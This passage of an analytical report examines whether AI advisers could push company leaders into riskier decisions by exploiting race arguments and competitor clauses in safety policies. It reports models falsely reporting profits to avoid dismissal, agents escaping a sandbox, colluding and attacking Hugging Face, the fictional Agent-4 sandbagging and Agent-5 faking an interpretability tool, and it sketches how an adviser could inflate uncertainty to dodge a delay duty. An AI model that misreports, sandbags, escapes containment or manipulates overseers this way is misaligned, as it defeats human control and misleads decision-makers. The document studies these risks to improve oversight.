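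The instruction made the models' judgements 6.8 percentage points more permissive. They were more willing to accept an expert's reassurance, rated problems as less severe, and recommended raising the alarm less often. The instruction had this effect even though it warned against both missing real risks and raising needless alarms.

A shift of that size would not change most decisions, but a standing instruction affects the answer to every question staff ask, and they may not know it is there. The instruction would lower the estimate of r, the chance of harm to others, in the earlier inequality, while a race argument raises p. A leader could then hear from the same model that the rival is dangerous and that the plan is fairly safe. The experiment involved an ordinary wish for profit, with no threat of failure, so it doesn't show whether a message about survival would have a larger effect.

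There is little evidence on the effect of financial trouble itself. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) did not detect more misaligned messages from AI agents whose revenue was falling in a simulated market. But its main estimate is compatible with the odds of such messages being anywhere from about a quarter of the usual level to more than double it, so it can't rule out a substantial effect.

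### Which route the experiments can detect

Researchers can detect whether a model has absorbed the framing in its prompt by giving it two descriptions of the same facts and comparing its advice. It is much harder to detect a model that chooses the framing itself, because in nearly all of these experiments the researchers supplied the danger, such as a deadline or a threat of dismissal, so the model didn't have to invent one.

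Researchers testing whether a model chooses how to frame a threat would have to start with a calm leader, keep the company's figures the same, and vary only what the model stands to gain. For example, the risky plan could widen the model's permissions in half of the trials. If the model described the rival as more dangerous in those trials, its own interest would be the likely reason.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) comes closest to giving a model an interest in keeping its own position. Four models acted as a firm's financial manager, and the prompt told them they would be dismissed if losses continued. All four reported the accounts correctly in two profitable years, but each sometimes reported a false profit to the board in the three loss-making years that followed. The false reports would help the models keep their position, but the researchers had put that motive in the prompt. The reports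 also hid a crisis, whereas a manipulative adviser in a race would exaggerate one.

Researchers have tested newer models on only parts of the question. Barkett and colleagues' adviser study used o4-mini, now well out of date, and none of the later experiments described here repeats it. Rong and colleagues tested much newer models, but on poker. It would be inexpensive to rerun the vice-president study on current systems, presenting the same company as threatened in one version and secure in another, and recording what the model recommends when it rejects a plan.

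Companies could run a simpler check by having someone rewrite a leader's question in neutral language and ask it again in a new conversation. If the advice changes, the model was probably responding to the leader's tone. Unchanged advice doesn't rule out that the model has its own reason to recommend the plan, since such a model might give the same answer whether the leader sounds calm or frightened.

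## Safety policies that let developers do less when competitors do less

Frontier developers publish safety policies that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Some of these policies include a rule based on a race argument, which lets the company take fewer precautions if a competitor is close behind or is taking fewer itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed rules of this kind.

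No AI is known to have influenced the wording of these rules or how a company used them. But a company can't apply them without estimating what its competitors are doing, so whoever makes that estimate helps decide how careful the company has to be.

### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. PC Gamer quotes its best-known pledge, to temporarily pause training more powerful models if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The pledge was never quite unconditional, and a footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

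Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and made competitors central to the policy. Anthropic now has one list of precautions it plans to take whatever others do, and a stricter list it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. The details below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The most important promise, called the lead clause here, applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

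A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, plausibly in part because of automated research.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show they have contained the risk. It must then match their precautions before going ahead. If competitors are close and at least one of them is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it can still choose to, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April revision.

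A separate rule covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add little to a danger that other companies' systems already create. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board.

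### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In a later announcement, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

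| | Anthropic's lead clause | Anthropic's marginal-risk rule | OpenAI's adjustment clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic is close to a highly capable model and no competitor is | The industry's risk is high, but Anthropic argues that it adds little | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Effect | Anthropic must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained | Anthropic may go ahead | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
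| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the argument is important | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Evidence needed | Clear evidence of the lead | A comparison with competitors | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk won't rise meaningfully |
| What the company must publish | Regular risk reports, but no separate notice | The comparison and its role in the decision, with redactions | An acknowledgement that it is making the adjustment |
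| Safeguards that remain if the company goes ahead | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and planned monitoring of internal AI work | The same | Safeguards stricter than the competitor's |

OpenAI must confirm something about a competitor before it can relax its normal requirements, so they stay in place when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's duty to delay, by contrast, begins only when it has clear evidence about its competitors, so it has no such duty under uncertainty. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

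OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor also limits how far two companies could weaken each other's safeguards. Suppose one company's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a model whose safeguards rate 3. Under such a clause, the first company could drop to 4, but the competitor could not then cite that 4 as a reason to go below 3. The limit still depends on the least careful developer, whose safeguards may be very weak.

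### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This condition is looser than Anthropic's or OpenAI's rule because it has no specific trigger, standard of evidence or duty to announce a change.

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also published in February 2025, Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it listed. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Meta would then have a reason to apply a lower risk level without invoking any exception, which outsiders might find hard to notice.

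### Why the companies want these rules, and how critics reply

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

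*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to take very burdensome precautions or pause. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep may lead it to report danger less honestly. This is a good argument for changing the old policy, but it doesn't show that the new duty should depend on what competitors do.

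Some critics answer that the companies helped create the race they now cite. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including the abandoned promise to slow down alone and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

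OpenAI faced a related suspicion that it wrote the clause in order to use it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's new framework followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The timing doesn't show that this was OpenAI's intent.

Another reply concerns China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI development to slow down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so slowing down only while ahead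 would not allow enough time.

People who make race arguments also tend to assume that a competitor will keep the same pace if the leader slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models, published ideas and leaked techniques. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

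This reply applies better to Chinese developers than to Anthropic's American competitors, which depend less on copying. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has argued that government action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but that lead would not trigger the lead clause if OpenAI or Google were close behind.

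Anthropic's conduct since February gives some support to its claim that it would still slow down voluntarily. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no safety incident had prompted the delay, and staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But a company can easily cancel a voluntary delay. Commenting on the pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced over the summer, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler said the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Fortune, 2026).

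On balance, the companies are right that pausing alone could make matters worse if a careless competitor is about to catch up. How often that happens depends on how large the lead is, how much the competitor copies and whether it would slow down too. The rules leave each company to estimate these things for itself.

### How an adviser could influence whether a clause applies

Anthropic does not say how many months count as "soon". Suppose that its staff take it to mean within six months, and that their best guess is that the nearest competitor is eight months away from a highly capable model. If they are confident that the true figure is between seven and ten months, the lead clause applies and Anthropic must delay until it can show that the risk is contained. If their best guess is still eight months but the range is four to 12, they do not have clear evidence of a lead, and the duty to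 delay does not apply.

A misaligned adviser that wanted its successor trained sooner would therefore not need to claim that a competitor was ahead. It could list true reasons for doubt, such as a rumour about a large training run, a few senior hires or an unexplained jump in a test score. Readers might take the wider range as a sign of careful work. The adviser would only have to make the leaders less sure, whereas in the first section's inequality it had to raise p, the chance of losing the company by waiting, far enough to outweigh the harm.

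OpenAI's clause would be harder to exploit, because an adviser would have to argue convincingly that a competitor had released a dangerous system with weak safeguards. Outsiders can test a released system, so a false claim is easier to expose. An adviser could more easily influence the assessment that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, because OpenAI makes it internally.

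By November 2026 the lead clause was no longer merely hypothetical. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. It said it was still evaluating the implications. It has not said publicly whether it considers itself far enough ahead for the lead clause to apply.

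The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's private data, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. But most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it. An estimate of a competitor's progress would be far less certain, because Anthropic doesn't have the competitor's data.

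In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and manipulate the evidence. It calls for very high standards of evidence when companies analyse threats from AI systems. It does not apply the same warning to the comparison with competitors, although a misaligned system could gain as much from distorting it.

The approval rules only partly fill this gap. The board and the Trust can reject a report, but if they rely on its competitor analysis, they will inherit any errors in it. An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The directors may therefore decide before the reviewer has finished. Anthropic says it is working towards completing the review before the decision.

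UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another update to these rules, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

### The missile gap

The United States once badly overestimated a rival's progress, even though it had far more analysts than any AI company has. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that it could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

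The agencies had estimated what Soviet industry could build, and many people took this as a forecast of what it would build. American spy planes had found few launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, so anyone who believed in a large force could suppose it was elsewhere. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production.

The estimates also tended to match the interests of the people who made them. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The evidence was thin enough to support a wide range of numbers, so this could happen without anyone lying.

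Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union, which the United States first recovered in August 1960, settled the matter. Over the next year, analysts could search most of the places where the missiles were supposed to be. The official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, but by September it was 10 to 25. The Soviet Union seems to have had about four operational missiles, so the 1958 forecast for 1961 was more than a hundred times too high, and the United States was well ahead.

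The correction came too late to prevent the American build-up. Kennedy had asked Congress in March 1961 to speed up the missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate was not the only reason for that decision. Still, once a government has funded a programme and hired people to run it, better information about the rival may not be enough to stop it.

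### An estimate from someone who did not propose the plan

The satellite photographs were useful because they did not depend on the Air Force's assumptions or on Khrushchev's claims. An AI company could likewise require a second estimate of its competitors' progress before it relaxes a safeguard or decides it has no duty to delay. The people who make this estimate should have no part in the proposed plan. They should work from the raw evidence, without first seeing the figure in the proposal, and report directly to the board.

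If the two estimates differ, the board learns that the case for going ahead depends on a disputed number. If they agree, the board can be somewhat more confident, but only if the estimates are independent. Two teams that use the same AI model to gather and summarise the evidence could repeat the same error or manipulation. At least one team would have to work without that model and check the original sources itself.

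Good evidence about competitors is harder to find than it was for missiles, because satellites can photograph a launch site but not a training method. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that unreleased internal models were behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its products would have missed much of this.

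Companies also have a reason to keep such information secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company had redacted parts of METR's report because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The redaction was sensible, but it leaves competitors to guess at the details, and a worried company may guess too high.

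An evaluator with access to several developers could reduce this problem by telling a board whether any competitor was likely to reach a given threshold within six months, without revealing how. The competitors would have to agree, and a yes could do harm because the board might hurry. But the board would at least be responding to evidence from inside the rival company rather than to a guess by whoever wanted the plan approved.

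## OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face

If crisis and rivalry make leaders bold, OpenAI's leaders had strong reasons to be bold in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice and, between the pauses, released the most capable model it had offered widely. A trial exposed the private messages of Krafton's chief executive. Nothing similar has happened at OpenAI, so most of what outsiders know about its leaders' reasons comes from the company's own announcements.

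### The attack and the missed warning

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it explains that it ran these tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. The agents escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission, and searched other companies' systems for ways to cheat on the tests. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days later. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It later called the attack a "warning shot".

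In late May, some OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Because of an ordinary failure to pass on that warning, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far this had gone. The tests restarted within days.

### What OpenAI held back and what it released

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. On 7 August it also slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the attack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that after new tests it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for cyber risk, one level above the rating of its earlier models. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws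 in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

OpenAI announced a broader pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

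Anthropic did not immediately follow. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and argued that its safeguards were strong enough for release. It cited its own tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests written to get around its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the attack, refused 59%. In a simulation based on the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after admitting its role in the attack, and limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

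Later that month, another research model gained internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. The company again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October.

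| Decision | Reasons to slow down | Reasons to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, announced 18 August | The attack and Astra's test results | Anthropic had said it did not need such a pause |
| Restart of the largest run, 28 August | OpenAI had published its report on the attack two days earlier | Costly delays to research |
| Release of Astra, 3 September | Its Critical rating | Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
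| Second training pause, late September | Another escape, and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers | The US Treasury Secretary had said that America could not pause |

### Several explanations fit the same decisions

The pauses suggest that a reputational crisis can make leaders cautious. OpenAI slowed down while it was in the news for its agents' attack, and it accepted delays that a rival had not yet accepted. But it also learned about Astra's abilities in those weeks, and it gave both the attack and those abilities as reasons. Its leaders may have been responding more to new evidence of danger than to embarrassment.

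The inequality from the first section shows how the leaders could pause and then release even if their fear of competitors stayed the same. The attack gave them reason to raise r, the chance of harm to outsiders. With that section's invented numbers, a leader who sees a 70% chance of losing the company by waiting acts when r is 5% but waits when r rises to 7%. Better safeguards could then bring r back to 5%, and the leader would act again.

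The Astra release suggests that competition still mattered to OpenAI. The company offered customers a model with its highest cyber rating so far only six weeks after disclosing the attack, and two days after Anthropic released a new model. In the week after the release, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also cited competition, saying that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the opposite view that week, writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes.

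OpenAI gave no competitive reason for the release date, and there is a more innocent explanation. The agents had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model in its normal ChatGPT set-up could be more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems in the same tests. If that is right, releasing a well-guarded product was consistent with delaying risky training. The release would also fit threat-rigidity, since launching models is what OpenAI has practised most.

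Similar incidents at other companies may have reduced how far OpenAI would fall behind by pausing, since its competitors might also have to repair their own systems. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios later wrote that every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, which would include Google. The UK AI Security Institute also documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, and only two of those actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

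This explanation is weaker for August than for late September. In August OpenAI could not count on Anthropic to slow down, but by late September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had publicly called for a slower pace. OpenAI also used the shared incidents as a defence. California sued the company on 16 November, blaming the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

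Researchers cannot separate these explanations using OpenAI's record alone, because the attack, the Astra results and the incidents at other companies all became public within about a month. They would need to compare OpenAI with a developer that had a similar crisis but no close rival, and with one that had close rivals but no crisis. Anthropic is the nearest comparison, but it had its own breaches and was watching OpenAI's response, so its decisions are not independent evidence.

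Still, OpenAI gave up some speed when the danger became concrete, which counts against the simplest version of the claim, that crisis and rivalry always make leaders reckless. The slowdown also gives some support to Greg Brockman's comment in 2018 that winning the race doesn't matter if everyone dies. But the delays OpenAI announced lasted weeks, so they show little about whether it would accept losing its lead.

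### Whether AI advice played a part

No published account reports an AI system advising Altman or his colleagues on any of these decisions. OpenAI attributed its August caution about Astra to test results and expert assessments. Its leaders may also have asked ChatGPT what to do, as Changhan Kim did at Krafton, but outsiders would not be able to tell.

California's lawsuit might eventually reveal more, since a lawsuit brought out Kim's messages. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The case centers on whether the company's testing was safe enough, so the lawyers may have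 little reason to ask what advice OpenAI's leaders took from a chatbot.

AI systems helped produce the evidence about the attack. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring also uses automated investigators to decide which activity deserves human attention.

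A misaligned system in either job could influence a decision to resume training without mentioning a competitor, just by leaving out evidence of danger, which would lower the leaders' estimate of r. Nothing suggests this happened at OpenAI, and the investigators' openness about the weak analysis makes it easier to correct.

One of the agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that the task didn't cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. It welcomed the message as "authorization", so the apparent permission may have mattered more than the deadline. The exchange shows one AI agent putting time pressure on another without any instruction from OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a person would have given in.

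### The outside checks

By mid-August a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was circulating among people at the leading AI companies. Axios wrote that the companies had joined forces to sign it, but noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A signature on such a letter gives outsiders nothing to inspect.

In September Amodei went further and promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic. These are outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman matched the pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that embedded evaluators are needed because outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release, which could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack.

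METR and Redwood had already run a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers could not separately disclose what it removed.

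On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. None has a brief to examine how its leaders make decisions.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Whether it might come across advice to leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, including during internal use | Possibly, if monitoring flags a conversation |
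| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, and how well its monitoring works | Unlikely, but it could test whether monitoring would catch manipulation |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Only in tests |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Unlikely |

Apollo's work comes closest. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. A model that exaggerated a competitor's progress to get a safeguard removed would seem to count. But OpenAI monitors for such things as unauthorised access, stolen data and attempts to defeat safeguards. A well-written memo about a competitor would probably not trigger an alert, so somebody would have to deliberately search the leaders'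 conversations to find it.

The assessors also can't easily learn about those conversations from staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which quotes her, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

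If an employee told Apollo about a troubling piece of advice, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, which is a useful protection.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders would probably depend on employees to learn what a leader had heard from an AI system, because assessors can see few other traces of such conversations.

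Anthropic has promised evaluators access closer to an employee's, which includes talking with staff and examining how it builds and deploys models. Its first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. An evaluator that wants to keep a client may hesitate to report that the client's leaders took bad advice.

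Both companies could close much of this gap by saving the AI conversations that informed any proposal to release a model or restart a paused run, including those of the staff who drafted it. An evaluator could read the relevant ones and report to the board before it decides. This would be intrusive, and leaders might stop asking candid questions or switch to private accounts. Limiting the rule to a few major decisions would reduce that problem, and a company could protect trade secrets by having the evaluator read the conversations on its premises.

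The board would also have to act on what it learned. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. If Apollo's team started when OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months will end in March 2027.

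## The AI 2027 scenario: an AI adviser and a rival two months behind

*AI 2027* is a well-known piece of fiction in which a misaligned AI argues for more freedom, something that happens in none of the real cases. It describes month by month how an AI company could lose control of its models. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, meant the story as a serious guess about the future. They call the leading American developer OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies.

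The story splits into two endings at a committee vote in October 2027. In one, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, people stay in control.

### The vote to keep using Agent-4

By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It has 10% of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20%, works at about half OpenBrain's pace, and seems more likely to fall further behind than to catch up. China would like an arms control treaty, but American officials prefer to increase their lead, and China's proposals fail. Nothing in the text suggests that an AI advised the officials to refuse.

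In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. It likes succeeding at tasks and speeding up AI progress, treats the company's rules as a nuisance, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

The company finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research tasks when random noise disrupts their workings, as if the model had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team asks the leaders to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

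A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

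This vote decides which ending follows, and it takes place before Agent-5, the story's highly persuasive AI, exists. Every argument the committee hears comes from a person. Agent-4 influences the vote by hiding its sabotage and lying about some of its research, which keeps the evidence against it weak. In the first section's inequality, the executives supply a high estimate of p, the chance of losing by waiting, while Agent-4 keeps the committee's estimate of r, the chance of harm to others, low.

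The executives' estimate also needed checking. If DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago and progresses at half the speed, it needs about four months to reach OpenBrain's current position. Nobody in the story asks for an independent estimate, even though the gap is half the case for continuing.

### What Agent-5 adds

In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 has read the company's internal messages and is better at office politics than any group of humans. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop and prevents that evidence from appearing. It also produces evidence that earns the committee's trust, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

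Agent-5 then shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy. It could develop very profitable products, lobby the government, carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy.

This decision comes closest of any in the story to the four-step claim, and it fits Dassanayake and colleagues' definition of a manipulation attack. But AI 2027 describes the committee as fairly easy to persuade. It had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was only a few months behind. Most of what persuaded the committee came from the race and the October vote. Agent-5 falsely reassured the committee about its own safety and turned a general wish to win into a specific grant of power to itself.

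DeepCent is now three months behind, so Agent-5 is also offering victory more than rescue. China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The President nods, and the race continues.

Again, people rather than the AI make the argument. American officials had already ignored China's approaches in August, before Agent-4 existed. Agent-5's promise of a decisive victory probably made the second refusal easier, but AI 2027 doesn't show Agent-5 giving advice on the treaty.

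The exchange also suggests that fear may not fully explain these decisions. In September the leaders continue because they might lose, and in November because they are ahead. If a race argument leads to the same action whether the rival is catching up or falling behind, the rival's position is no longer a reason for that action. A leader could test for this by asking the adviser what gap, large or small, would justify stopping.

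By 2028, the AI Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to much of the government and makes the race argument itself. It convinces the American military that China is using AI to build new drones and missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to resist China's will be ready within a few months. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

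Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. Each warns its own country about the rival and recommends a build-up in response, which helps make the other AI's warnings come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say that the warnings are false, and by 2029 both countries have frightening new weapons. Independent estimates of the rival's strength would not expose the collusion, because inspectors would find real factories. They would have to find out who had recommended the build-up in each country.

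But this argument comes too late to decide the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

### The ending in which the committee slows down

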